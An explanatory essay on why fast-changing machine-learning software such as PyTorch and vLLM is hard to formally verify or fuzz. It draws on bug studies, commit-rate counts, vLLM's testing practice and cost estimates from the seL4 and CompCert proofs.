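# Why fast-changing machine-learning software is hard to verify or fuzz, and what is done instead

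## What machine-learning software consists of, and what proof or fuzzing would have to show

Machine-learning software is the code that trains neural networks and runs them afterwards. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with instructions for combining them with an input, mostly by matrix multiplication. Few people who build networks write that arithmetic themselves. They use a framework, such as PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, which supplies the operations and the code for training. To run a finished language model for many users at once, they add an inference engine, such as vLLM.

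Formal verification and fuzzing can give unusually strong evidence about what a program does. Formal verification produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification. Fuzzing runs the program on a huge number of generated inputs to look for failures. A common claim is that neither can keep up with machine-learning software, which is large, mixes several languages, runs partly on graphics processors (GPUs) and changes dozens of times a day.

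Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model on somebody else's computers without letting the host read the weights. For models whose theft would be dangerous, the paper repeats a requirement from the research organisation RAND that developers fix in advance, audit and sign the code that handles the decrypted weights. The audit must establish that this code does not leak them. If that code includes an inference engine and its framework, the audit has to cover both in full.

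Correctness here means the correctness of the software, which is separate from the behaviour of the trained network. A bug is an error in the software, such as the engine computing one step of the network wrongly and giving users garbled text. Bad medical advice that results from what a language model's weights encode is not a bug in this sense if the software multiplied those weights correctly.

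### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the processor

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. Its shape lists the size of each dimension, so a matrix with two rows and three columns has the shape [2, 3]. Its data type fixes how the machine stores each number, for example as a 32-bit or a 16-bit floating-point value. Multiplying A, of shape [m, k], by B, of shape [k, n], gives a matrix C of shape [m, n] whose entries are

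Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

A PyTorch user multiplies two matrices by writing `C = torch.mm(A, B)`. That line can lead to more than 20 C++ function calls before the arithmetic starts, according to Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026), which traces a different operation along the path that most operations share. The Python call first enters a C++ function that checks the types of the arguments and converts them from Python objects to C++ ones. PyTorch's build tools generate this function from a file that lists each built-in operator with its signature, so a good deal of the code that runs doesn't exist until someone builds the framework. A proof about that code has to deal with either the generator or its output.

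Next comes the dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that picks the code to run. A PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang (2020) describes it as a table for every operator, with a pointer to one implementation for each "dispatch key". A key stands for a kind of device (CPU, or CUDA for Nvidia GPUs) or for some service that cuts across all operators. *How does the dispatcher work?*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, gives the rule for choosing among them. Every tensor carries a set of keys, and each thread of the program keeps one set of keys to add and another to leave out:

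active keys = (tensor keys ∪ added keys) − excluded keys

The active key with the highest priority runs first. When a program multiplies two matrices on a GPU during training with automatic precision switched on, the precision key runs first and converts both matrices to 16-bit numbers, because GPUs multiply those faster. It then excludes itself and sends the call back through the dispatcher. The autograd key runs next and records what PyTorch will need later to compute gradients, the derivatives used to adjust the weights. The call then reaches the CUDA entry and a kernel, the low-level routine that carries out one tensor operation on a CPU or GPU. The same line of Python can therefore run different code, depending partly on thread settings made by another part of the program.

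An answer in the forum thread *How at::mm works?* follows the GPU call through two more PyTorch functions into cuBLAS, a matrix library whose source code Nvidia does not publish. *torch.backends* (2020), a PyTorch documentation page last updated in June 2026, still gives cuBLAS as the default. It also lists settings that select a different library and others that allow lower-precision arithmetic inside the multiplication, which changes the results. For convolutions, another common operation, one setting makes Nvidia's cuDNN library time several algorithms and keep the fastest, so the choice of code depends on a measurement at run time.

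On CPUs, too, the code that multiplies matrices depends on the machine and the inputs. In *Matrix multiplication implementation in PyTorch*, developers explain that on a Mac the call usually ends in an Apple library, but that 16-bit matrices go to a kernel written by PyTorch's programmers, since Apple's library apparently does not handle them. For batches of matrices, an answer in *Matrix multiplication source code?* describes a simple built-in kernel for very small inputs and Intel's MKL library, where available, for larger ones. Tests that use only very small matrices would therefore miss the library used for larger ones.

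PyTorch also has a compiler, which can build a new kernel for a particular model. Debian's *mm.py*, a source file from the compiler in PyTorch 2.6, contains a template for a matrix-multiplication kernel, with blanks for the sizes. It also contains code that chooses among this template, several others and the ready-made kernel. A kernel built this way does not exist until the user's program runs.

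*Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) puts the serving engine vLLM at the top of a six-layer stack, above the model files, the framework, Nvidia's GPU libraries, a platform that spreads work across machines, and the hardware. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the engine into parts. A model loader copies the weights from a file onto the device. A request parser reads each user's prompt and settings, an input processor splits the prompt into tokens (the word fragments a language model works on), and a job manager runs many requests at once. A resource manager allocates memory, including the cache of intermediate results that saves the engine from recomputing earlier tokens. Outsiders can supply data in at least two places, the request and the model file, and the kernels underneath receive shapes and values derived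 from both.

### What a proof or a fuzzing run has to establish

PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025), a guide for makers of new chips, contains a short kernel that illustrates the technical terms. It computes the absolute value of every number in a tensor. It first checks that it has one input and one output, that both hold 32-bit floating-point numbers, and that their shapes match. Then, if the numbers are next to each other in memory, a loop writes each result directly to the output. Otherwise, the loop fills a temporary tensor, which the kernel copies to the output.

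A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. For this kernel, it could require that output[i] = |input[i]| for every i, and that the kernel touches no memory outside its own tensors. The second requirement is for memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. The shape check protects memory safety in this kernel. Without that check, and if no earlier code caught the mismatch, an input of 100 numbers and an output with room for 10 would make the loop write 90 numbers over whatever is next in memory.

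Formally verifying the kernel would mean producing a machine-checked proof that it meets this specification for every input of every length. Such a proof requires a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what each construct of a programming language or machine does. Here the semantics would have to cover the relevant parts of C++ and the PyTorch helper functions that the kernel calls. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on why so little software has such proofs, lists missing semantics and proof tools first among the reasons, followed by the cost of using the tools and the risk that nobody adopts the verified code.

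Matrix multiplication is harder to specify than absolute value. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so adding the same terms in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and no practical kernel satisfies the formula for Cᵢⱼ exactly. A specification therefore has to state a tolerance, and a sensible tolerance depends on the data type and on those precision switches. Memory safety is much easier to prove, because whether a multiplication stays inside its buffers depends on shapes and layouts and hardly ever on rounding.

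A coverage-guided fuzzer runs the program on mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new code to mutate further. It produces raw bytes, but the absolute-value kernel takes tensors, so somebody has to write a harness, a small program that turns the bytes into a valid call. The first byte might set the number of dimensions, the next few their sizes, and the rest the contents. If the harness also picked the data type at random, the kernel would reject most of the inputs, because it accepts only one type. Testers call the share of generated inputs that a function accepts the validity rate.

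Branch coverage is the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests have executed. If every tensor from the harness is contiguous in memory, the tests execute only one of the two outcomes of the kernel's layout decision and never run the copying code. Even full branch coverage would leave almost all possible inputs untested. A tensor of ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible contents, and PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, including variants, according to its guide.

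A fuzzer also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a result is wrong. The simplest oracle reports a failure when the process crashes. For absolute value, also checking for negative outputs would catch more bugs, though a kernel that returned zero everywhere would still pass. Checking only for crashes can also miss memory errors, because a stray write can land on memory that the program owns and do no visible harm for a while. Testers therefore usually add a sanitizer, a tool that reports such errors as they happen.

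### What goes wrong in practice

TensorFlow has the best-known history of memory-safety problems. In *IvySyn*, Christou, Jin and colleagues count more than 280 CVE numbers (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for such problems in TensorFlow in 2021 and 2022 alone. Much of this is because Python protects its users from memory errors but the C++ kernels underneath do not, so a kernel that doesn't check its arguments exposes Python users to those errors. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary Python call to TensorFlow's edit-distance operator, which measures how far apart two sequences are, supplies huge negative numbers as positions in a sequence, and the kernel writes to memory through an invalid pointer. A cloud service that passes its customers' input to such a kernel exposes the flaw to all of them. The total also reflects how hard people searched and how readily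 the project assigned numbers, so it is a poor basis for ranking frameworks. Christou and colleagues note that PyTorch's code has similar flaws.

The best evidence on inference engines is the bug study by Liu and colleagues. They randomly sampled closed bug reports, up to 1 December 2024, from the public repositories of each of five engines (llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM), discarded reports that were not really bugs, and classified the remaining 929 by hand. Some bugs have more than one symptom, so the symptom counts add up to 932.

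| Symptom | All phases | While loading or serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 363 |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 121 |
| Feature failure | 107 | 93 |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 53 |
| Hang | 35 | 30 |
| Silent error | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 932 | 664 |

About 65% of the symptoms in the study are crashes, but that figure probably overstates how useful it is to look for crashes. Of the 603 crashes, 240 happened while someone was installing the engine or converting a model file, for example when a compilation stopped because a header file was missing. Once the engine is loading or serving a model, 301 of 664 symptoms (45%) are not crashes. The study also counts any unexpected termination as a crash, not only memory corruption. One of its bugs is a Python program that tries to read an attribute that an object does not have.

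The study also sorts the causes of the bugs into 28 kinds in five groups. Faulty functionality accounts for 41% of causes, incompatible environments for 29%, configuration for 23%, and input/output handling and resource management for about 4% each. One bug in the environment group was a package missing from a vLLM installation image, and no proof about a kernel would have helped with it. A proof could have helped with another vLLM bug, in which the engine miscalculated the position encoding (which tells a network where each token stands in the text) and produced different tokens from the original model. But the proof would have needed a specification of the right answer, because proving memory safety would not have ruled out the error.

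Wrong text is hard to detect because a language model has many acceptable outputs. Liu and colleagues studied how users had noticed 102 bugs that produced unexpected tokens. In 37 cases the sign was garbled characters, and in 20 it was meaningless text. Another 17 bugs produced outputs that differed between settings or machines even with all randomness off, 15 produced answers of abnormal length and 13 produced endless repetition. The team tested llama.cpp with automatically generated combinations of settings, using these signs and crashes as oracles, and found two new bugs, which the developers confirmed and fixed. The trial was small, but it suggests that the signs are usable.

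The sample of public bug reports probably understates memory-safety flaws, because projects commonly ask people to report vulnerabilities privately. Only four of the sampled bugs concern the faulty release of resources, the kind the study singles out as a possible cause of memory corruption.

### Two forms of the claim

"Verification is infeasible" can mean two things about software like this. The strong form is that nobody can prove a whole framework or engine correct, or fuzz it to high coverage, and keep the result valid as developers rapidly merge changes. The weak form is that nobody can do this for any useful part, even a single kernel, file loader or request parser. "Strong" and "weak" refer to how much assurance is supposed to be out of reach. The weak form is logically the bolder claim, because it rules out small successes that the strong form allows.

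People who work on verification mostly argue about where the limit lies between these two. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats projects of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet that depends on large advances in AI, and widely used codebases under 200,000 lines as a safer bet with tools that exist or are emerging. *High Voltage*, a project run by the verification company Galois with Math, Inc., aims to prove that roughly 1,200 lines of networking code in the Linux kernel follow their protocol and are memory safe, on a schedule that Galois considers infeasible for manual methods. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from August 2026, proposes formal methods for selected components of a facility that guards model weights, and accepts fixed software as one of the operating constraints. That plan contradicts the weak form, and it avoids the half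 of the strong form that concerns software changing faster than it can be proved.

A single proved kernel that developers keep in use would refute the weak form of the claim. The strong form depends on how the amount of code and its rate of change compare with the effort needed to prove or fuzz each line.

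## Counting the code and how fast it changes

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses code size as one measure of a proof project's risk, so anyone considering such a project needs a line count early on. PyTorch and vLLM release announcements give the number of contributors and commits (recorded code changes), but not the number of lines. Reviewers have to count the lines themselves, and the total depends a good deal on what they include.

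### Lines and operators

Running the free tool `cloc` as `cloc --vcs=git .` at the top of a copy of the repository counts blank lines, comments and code separately for Python, C++, CUDA and other languages. The command skips submodules, which are other projects' repositories that Git pulls in at a fixed version, such as PyTorch's copy of oneDNN, a library of CPU kernels. It also misses the C++ that PyTorch's build tools generate, unless the reviewer builds the framework and counts the output too. `cloc` identifies languages mainly by file extension, so it counts some GPU code as Python. Many of vLLM's kernels are in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels inside Python files, and the matrix-multiplication template in PyTorch's compiler is C++ text in a Python file.

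Counting only the code in each repository is a fair way to compare two projects. An audit of the code that handles the weights also needs to count submodules and separately installed libraries, though outsiders cannot count the code in cuBLAS.

The single file that ran models on the GPU in vLLM's previous engine design had more than 6,000 lines, according to *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive*, an undated walkthrough on a personal website. That is about five times the size of the Linux code that Galois has set out to formally verify.

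PyTorch's operators are easier to count, because the project lists them in a file named `native_functions.yaml`, where each entry starts with `- func:`. But one mathematical operation often has several entries, such as one that returns a new tensor, one that overwrites its input and one that writes into a tensor the caller supplies. These variants also affect the number of operators that have the rules PyTorch needs to handle tensors split across several GPUs. According to PyTorch (2026), 1,239 operators had such rules in version 2.14, up from 585 in January. Part of the growth came from code that derives rules for variants automatically, which covered hundreds more operators according to PyTorch's notes for version 2.13. A proof effort that counts mathematical operations and a fuzzing effort that counts entries will therefore report very different progress on the same code.

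For vLLM, the number of combinations of model and hardware is a more useful count. Luu, an engineer on the project, writes in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that the engine supports more than 1,000 model architectures and more than 600 types of accelerator. Most of the more than 600,000 possible pairs don't matter to anyone, but the developers can test only a small fraction of the rest.

### Commits per day

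In June 2026, vLLM's developers merged 1,918 commits into the main branch, the shared copy of the code they make releases from. Luu puts this at 64 a day and compares it with PyTorch.

PyTorch's own figures support the comparison. PyTorch 2.12 came out on 13 May 2026, and three more versions followed at intervals of about eight weeks. Dividing the commits in each release by the days since the previous one gives a rough daily rate, because developers stop adding most changes to a release some time before they publish it.

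vLLM has aimed for a release every two weeks since November 2025, so the table divides its commits by 14 days.

| Release | Commits | Contributors | Commits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.13, July 2026 | 3,328 | 526 | 59 |
| PyTorch 2.14, September 2026 | 2,995 | 487 | 53 |
| PyTorch 2.15, October 2026 | 3,117 | 583 | 56 |
| vLLM 0.20.0 | 752 | 320 | 54 |
| vLLM 0.21.0 | 367 | 202 | 26 |
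| vLLM 0.22.0 | 459 | 230 | 33 |
| vLLM 0.26.0 | 411 | 212 | 29 |
| vLLM 0.28.0 | 584 | 270 | 42 |
| vLLM 0.29.0 | 594 | 277 | 42 |

PyTorch's commit rate is steady. For vLLM, 64 commits a day is probably too high as a typical rate. At that pace, two weeks would bring about 900 commits, but the six releases in the table average 528, and Luu also says a release has about 500. June may have been unusually busy, or the two counts may cover different things. Both projects still get dozens of commits a day.

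Commits also vary widely in what they do. Several of the 538 changes in vLLM 0.11.0 only fix typos in the documentation, while another deletes the old engine's central class. A commit rate shows how often somebody has to check whether a proof or a harness still applies, but not how often one stops applying.

### How vLLM tests what it merges

vLLM's test system shows what keeping up costs with ordinary tests, which are much cheaper than proofs. In June it used 13 million minutes of machine time, with 1,400 machines running at the peak. That is nearly 25 years of computing in one month, or about 113 hours for every merged commit, although the total also includes nightly runs and changes that nobody merged. Outside organisations donate much of the hardware, which Luu values at millions of dollars a year.

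A proposed change first goes through light checks such as formatting. When a maintainer thinks it is ready, a script picks tests based on the files it touches, from a suite of 266 jobs in 37 groups. A documentation change may start a handful of jobs, and a change to important kernels may start more than 100. The jobs run on 58 pools of machines with different hardware. Most use the same software image, which fixes the version of every dependency.

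A test result takes one to two hours on average. At the rates above, two to five other changes typically land on the main branch in that time, so a passing result often applies to a slightly outdated version of the code. The script also relies on a manually maintained list of which tests go with which files, and Luu writes that this list quickly goes out of date.

To catch regressions that the pre-merge tests miss, a program runs the whole suite every night, compares the results with the previous night's and looks for the commit that caused any new failure. It proposes reverting about 1.5 commits a day and identifies the right failure and commit around 70% of the time. So the pre-merge tests miss roughly one correctly diagnosed regression a day.

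Errors that don't cause a crash need other tests. In May 2026, vLLM 0.20.0 reached users with two faults. One broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs when it was spread over several of them, and the other badly slowed a DeepSeek model on a particular Nvidia system. The project had no tests that ran these models end to end on that hardware, and it had to publish two emergency patches within days. The developers have since built a nightly test of 17 combinations of model and hardware, which measures speed and scores the models' answers on mathematics, reasoning and using software tools. This gives them a coarse oracle for wrong text, since a fault that spoils a few answers in a thousand could easily be hidden by the normal variation in scores.

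The vLLM release manager starts from the commit on the main branch with the best recent test results. Every candidate has to pass the full test suite, the speed tests and the accuracy tests, and if none passes by the end of the week, the release is delayed. vLLM then ships as 7 installable packages and 11 container images for different processors and versions of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming platform. A proof about the Nvidia kernels would not cover the separate AMD build.

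The team doesn't yet know how much of the code its tests reach. Luu lists a coverage report as still to do, and writes that the team can't be sure the tests exercise all of the codebase.

### What each kind of change breaks

A new model usually doesn't affect existing proofs, but it adds code that has no proof. Between 15 October and 12 November 2026, vLLM (2026) published nine posts announcing support for a new model on the day of its release, several of them with new kernels. AI agents helped optimise some of the kernels from this period, so the amount of new code may well grow. New kernels have the usual faults. The release notes for vLLM 0.29.0 list fixes for 32-bit integer overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage, in kernels for long inputs and for compressed weights. A harness for an older kernel would keep working but would never reach the new ones.

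When developers rewrite a kernel without changing what its operator computes, a specification and a harness written for the operator remain largely usable, but a proof about the old implementation doesn't apply to the new one. For example, PyTorch used to run most operations on Apple GPUs through an Apple framework, and its developers have been replacing that framework's implementations with their own kernels. PyTorch 2.13 included new kernels for sorting, summing and copying values by index, and PyTorch 2.14 added kernels for the median and three-dimensional convolution, among others.

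Some interface changes break a harness in ways that are easier to notice than others. PyTorch 2.13 changed the type of pointer that its C++ code uses for steps in the gradient record, and removed functions that outside extensions called to manage shared memory. PyTorch warns that extensions using the removed functions will not compile, so the failure of a harness that used them would be obvious. The same release changed two oneDNN convolution operators to return a new tensor instead of overwriting one of their inputs and returning it. A harness that calls them still compiles and runs, but it checks the wrong memory if its oracle reads the result from the old input.

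A dependency can change while the project's own code stays the same. One vLLM test passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, with no relevant change to vLLM, because the build had picked up a new version of FlashInfer, a kernel library. vLLM's developers now hold dependencies at fixed versions and run the full test suite whenever they update them. Dependencies still change often. vLLM 0.20.0 moved to CUDA 13.0 and PyTorch 2.11, vLLM 0.21.0 required a newer C++ standard, and PyTorch 2.15 changed its default from CUDA 13.0 to 13.2. The vLLM 0.29.0 notes list a fix for a heap overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, that occurred with version 2.31 and later of NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. Even a correct proof that vLLM used its buffers safely with an older NCCL might not have ruled out this overflow.

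In November 2026 the vLLM project described moving its CUDA build to PyTorch's stable binary interface, a fixed set of conventions for calls between compiled programs. Compatible PyTorch upgrades no longer require rebuilding vLLM. But the PyTorch code behind the interface still changes, so any proof that relies on its behaviour must be checked again.

Replacing an engine's core does the most damage to existing proofs. According to vLLM's announcement, its developers introduced a new engine, V1, in 2025. They replaced the scheduler, cache manager, sampler and request server, but kept the model code and GPU kernels of the old engine, V0. vLLM 0.8.0 made V1 the default where it was ready, 0.10.0 began deleting V0, and 0.11.0 removed the rest of V0, including its tests. These changes would have made a proof about the V0 scheduler obsolete, while a proof about a shared kernel would have remained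 valid at least until someone changed that kernel.

The replacement was soon partly rewritten. vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* cites "several fundamental design mistakes" in V1 and sets out a rewrite of the part that prepares batches of requests and runs the model. It describes the rewrite as not yet "rigorously tested". vLLM's *v0.22.0* made the new runner the default for one family of models, and 0.29.0, about 14 weeks later on the normal schedule, made it the default for all of them. The old runner remains for some AMD models and for features that the new one lacks, so a review of vLLM 0.29.0 has to cover both or rule one out by configuration.

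PyTorch has done something similar with the code that connects it to NCCL. The rewritten version was optional in PyTorch 2.14 and became the default eight weeks later in 2.15, which replaced one large body of code with another for most users. Two settings bring back the old version.

### Which files hold still

Files in a fast-moving repository don't all change at the same rate, and some of vLLM's are meant to be stable. The main file of its new model runner opens with a note telling developers to "be paranoid about changing this file" and to keep anything specific to one model out of it. There is some reason to doubt that this will work, because vLLM's *Model Runner V2* attributes the trouble with the previous runner to features and optimisations that developers added bit by bit. The project's history can show whether the rule is working.

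Git can also measure the share of commits that touch native code, meaning code that compiles to run directly on a CPU or GPU, where memory errors are the main worry. The first of these commands counts all commits to the main branch in June 2026, and the second only those that changed a native source file:

```
git rev-list --count --first-parent \
  --since="2026-06-01 00:00" --until="2026-07-01 00:00" main

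git rev-list --count --first-parent \
  --since="2026-06-01 00:00" --until="2026-07-01 00:00" main \
  -- '*.c' '*.cc' '*.cpp' '*.h' '*.cu' '*.cuh' '*.mm' '*.metal'
```

Dividing the second number by the first gives the native share, which will be too low unless the reviewer also includes in the second number the Python files that contain Triton kernels or C++ templates. Replacing the patterns with a single file name gives that file's rate of change.

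These rates show how long a result is likely to stay current. If a project merges r commits a day and a share s of them touches some part of the code, the average wait between changes to that part is

1 / (r × s) days.

PyTorch receives 56 commits a day, or about one every 26 minutes. A part of the repository that one commit in 1,000 touches changes about every 18 days, and a part that one in 10,000 touches changes about every six months. The part has to include everything the proof relies on, such as shared header files and helper functions. A proof about a kernel that nobody has edited for a year can therefore still rely on code that changes often, if the kernel calls functions that developers edit every week.

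## Estimating the cost of a full proof and its upkeep

Estimating the work of a full proof and its upkeep from line counts and commit rates requires knowing how much work each line takes. The best-documented figures come from two proofs written by hand, one for the seL4 microkernel and one for the CompCert compiler. A much smaller program shows what the work consists of.

### Proving one loop

This C function stores the absolute values of `n` numbers in a block of memory with room for `m`:

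```c
int abs_all(const float *in, size_t n, float *out, size_t m) {
    if (n > m) return -1;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = fabsf(in[i]);
    return 0;
}
```

The function's specification consists of a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must satisfy. The precondition is that `in` points to n readable numbers, `out` points to m writable ones, and the two blocks don't overlap. The postcondition is that if n ≤ m, the function returns 0 and out[j] = |in[j]| for every j below n. Otherwise it returns −1. In both cases it writes nowhere else. Verification engineers write such a claim as a Hoare triple, {P} c {Q}, which means that if P holds before the code c runs, Q holds afterwards.

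Since n can be any number, nobody can check the passes through the loop one by one. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here it is

i ≤ n ≤ m, and out[j] = |in[j]| for every j < i.

The engineer then proves a few lemmas, which are small theorems that the main proof uses. The invariant holds at the start because i is 0, the size check has excluded n > m, and there is no j below 0. For each pass, the engineer assumes that the invariant holds and that i < n. Then i < m, so the read and the write stay in bounds. The write makes out[i] correct and can't change `in`, because the blocks don't overlap. Adding 1 to i leaves i ≤ n, so the invariant holds again. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant implies the postcondition. The loop stops because n − i falls by one on each pass.

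The engineer writes these steps in a proof script, and a proof checker such as Isabelle or Coq rejects any step that doesn't follow by the rules of logic. It doesn't establish whether the specification is the one people wanted. Many PyTorch operators, for example, have a variant that overwrites its input, but this proof doesn't apply to a call in which `out` and `in` are the same block. To cover that call, somebody would have to weaken the precondition and prove the function again.

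### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small version of the core of an operating system (and no relation of the kernels that multiply matrices). It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, which people usually round to 10,000. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved it in Isabelle. Their top-level specification defines the effect of every call that a program can make to the microkernel. A second, more detailed specification fixes the algorithms and data structures. The team proved that the second specification does only what the first allows, and that the C code does only what the second allows. It follows that the C code never crashes, never follows a null pointer and never gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

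The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 lines of C as verified at that stage. The team later spent about two more person-years proving that the compiled program matches the C, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

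The proof leaves out some features that are common in machine-learning software. It covers only a single processor, and the version for several processors remains unverified. It also covers only a subset of C that bans calls through function pointers, and PyTorch's dispatcher is a table of such pointers. C++ would be another obstacle. Klein and colleagues describe two earlier projects that tried to verify operating-system kernels in C++, both of which produced a precise model of much of the language but did not verify any substantial part of a kernel.

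The proof took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Of those 11, eight went into the proof step between the two specifications, where the team spent 80% of its effort proving more than 150 invariants. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new microkernel to take six person-years, or eight including writing the microkernel. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mistakenly gives eight person-years for the proof alone.

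CompCert translates a large subset of C into machine instructions. The theorem in Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* is that if CompCert successfully compiles a program that never does anything undefined, such as reading outside an array, the compiled code behaves exactly as the source does. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so Leroy relies on ordinary testing to check that CompCert accepts useful programs. The proof doesn't cover the parser, the assembler or the linker, and it relies on Coq and on the tools that turn Coq code into a running program. Errors do turn up in the unproved parts, such as the minor issues that version 3.13 fixed in July 2023 in the code that reads C.

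Leroy reports that CompCert's 42,000 lines of Coq took about three person-years of work. The cyber-resilience essay gives six person-years, perhaps partly because CompCert has grown since Leroy's paper. About 14% of Leroy's 42,000 lines, or 5,900, define the compiler itself. Another 10% define the semantics of the languages, and the rest are the proof.

### Where the quadratic estimate comes from

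Neither project shows how the cost grows with size. The usual estimate of that growth combines three results, drawn mostly from seL4's own records, that Klein, Andronick and colleagues bring together in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017).

The specification grows in proportion to the code, so n lines of code need a specification of size about S = a × n, where a is a constant. Across the calls that seL4 offers, the researchers found a correlation of 0.92 between the lines of top-level specification and the lines of C behind each call.

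Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large proofs, with about 215,000 lines of proof script in total. They measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the different definitions in it. Within each project, the number of lines in a lemma's proof rose roughly with the square of that count.

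Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks and lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4. The effort is therefore about c × b × S², which becomes c × b × a² × n² when S is replaced by a × n.

Nobody has to measure the three constants separately, because a finished project supplies their combined value. If L lines took P person-years, then c × b × a² = P/L², and

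effort = P × (n/L)².

The cyber-resilience essay uses seL4 as the reference, with L = 10,000 lines and P = 20 person-years. A codebase of 100,000 lines is ten times as long, so it needs 10² = 100 times the work, or 2,000 person-years. The last column shows the estimate if better tools made the work ten times faster.

| Lines of code | Person-years at seL4's pace | Person-years with a tenfold speed-up |
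|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

Forty people would need five years for 200 person-years of work and 500 years for 20,000. Because effort grows with the square of code length, a tenfold speed-up from better tools would let the same team prove a codebase only √10, or about 3.2, times as long in the same time. The essay caps the effort at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work behind the whole Linux kernel. At seL4's pace, that would be enough to prove 10,000 × √(7,500/20), or about 194,000 lines. With the tenfold speed-up, it would be enough for about 612,000.

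### How far to trust it

Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, offers a plausible reason for the square in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). He argues that the work of preserving an invariant depends on how much data it involves and how much code can change that data. A program twice as long tends to have about twice as many invariants, and each has to be preserved across twice as much code, so the work roughly quadruples.

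The evidence for the estimate is thinner. Matichuk and colleagues compared small and large lemmas within one project, so the estimate assumes that small and large programs differ in the same way. The constant b varied widely between projects, and the fit weakened in most of them unless the researchers ignored definitions that a lemma mentioned but its proof never used. Klein and colleagues reported in 2017 that a wider survey of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, though software proofs were the most common among the best fits. They also noted that nobody had yet shown that the number of definitions tracks the number of lines in a specification.

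Heiser's list of code and proof sizes for several verified systems, two of them anonymous, allows a rough check of the square law. The last column below applies the law to lines of code, starting from seL4.

| System | Type of prover | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8,500 | 165,000 | (reference) |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6,500 | 95,000 | 96,000 |
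| SeKVM | interactive | 3,800 | 24,000 | 33,000 |
| Ironclad | automatic | 7,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 |
| Anonymous system 1 | automatic | 4,600 | 11,000 | 48,000 |
| Anonymous system 2 | automatic | 500 | 5,000 | 600 |

The square law predicts proof length quite well for systems verified with an interactive prover, where a person guides the proof. The match for CertiKOS is partly luck, because its specification is less than a third as long as seL4's, and applying the law to lines of specification would predict only about 13,000 lines of proof. Automatic provers search for the steps themselves, and two of the systems verified with them needed less than a third of the predicted proof. Heiser doubts that such tools will soon be able to verify anything as complex as seL4. The 500-line system needed almost nine times the predicted amount, probably because every project requires some fixed work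 that the square law leaves out. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low for a single small kernel.

CompCert is a second check on the formula, although a line of Coq is not equivalent to a line of C. For 5,900 lines, the formula gives seven person-years, while Leroy reports three.

None of these programs is longer than seL4, so the figure for a million lines extends the curve to a program a hundred times the size of the only reference project. The choice of inputs also changes the estimate for smaller programs. For 100,000 lines, starting from the six person-years that the seL4 team expected a repeat to take lowers the estimate to 600 person-years, while scaling all 20 person-years up from the 7,500 lines that the team actually verified raises it to about 3,600. Even if the million-line estimate is fifty times too high, proving a framework of that size by hand would still take 4,000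 person-years.

Modular code could greatly reduce the effort of a full proof. If effort grows with the square of code size, verifying k independent parts of equal size takes 1/k as much effort as verifying the whole program at once. A million lines made up of 100 independent parts of 10,000 lines each would take 100 × 20 = 2,000 person-years instead of 200,000. Heiser calls this argument "vastly over-simplified", since the parts' specifications are usually larger in total than a single specification of the whole, and the proof must also show that the parts work together. He also thinks modularity would not have helped seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else.

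Machine-learning code probably falls between these extremes. An absolute-value kernel uses little besides the tensors it receives, so it should be fairly easy to separate from the rest of the program. The dispatcher chooses which code to run partly from thread settings that other parts of the program can change, so a proof about it would need invariants that cover much more of the program.

### Proving less

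The effort also depends on how much the specification requires. Heiser gives the example of a function that sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output is in order and has the right length, a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every output number to occur in the input rules out that function, but still allows [0, 0, 1] as the sorted form of [1, 0, 1]. A full specification must also require each number to appear as often as it did in the input. The code stays the same, but each stronger specification needs a longer proof. What "verified" means for a PyTorch sorting kernel therefore depends on which of these specifications the proof used.

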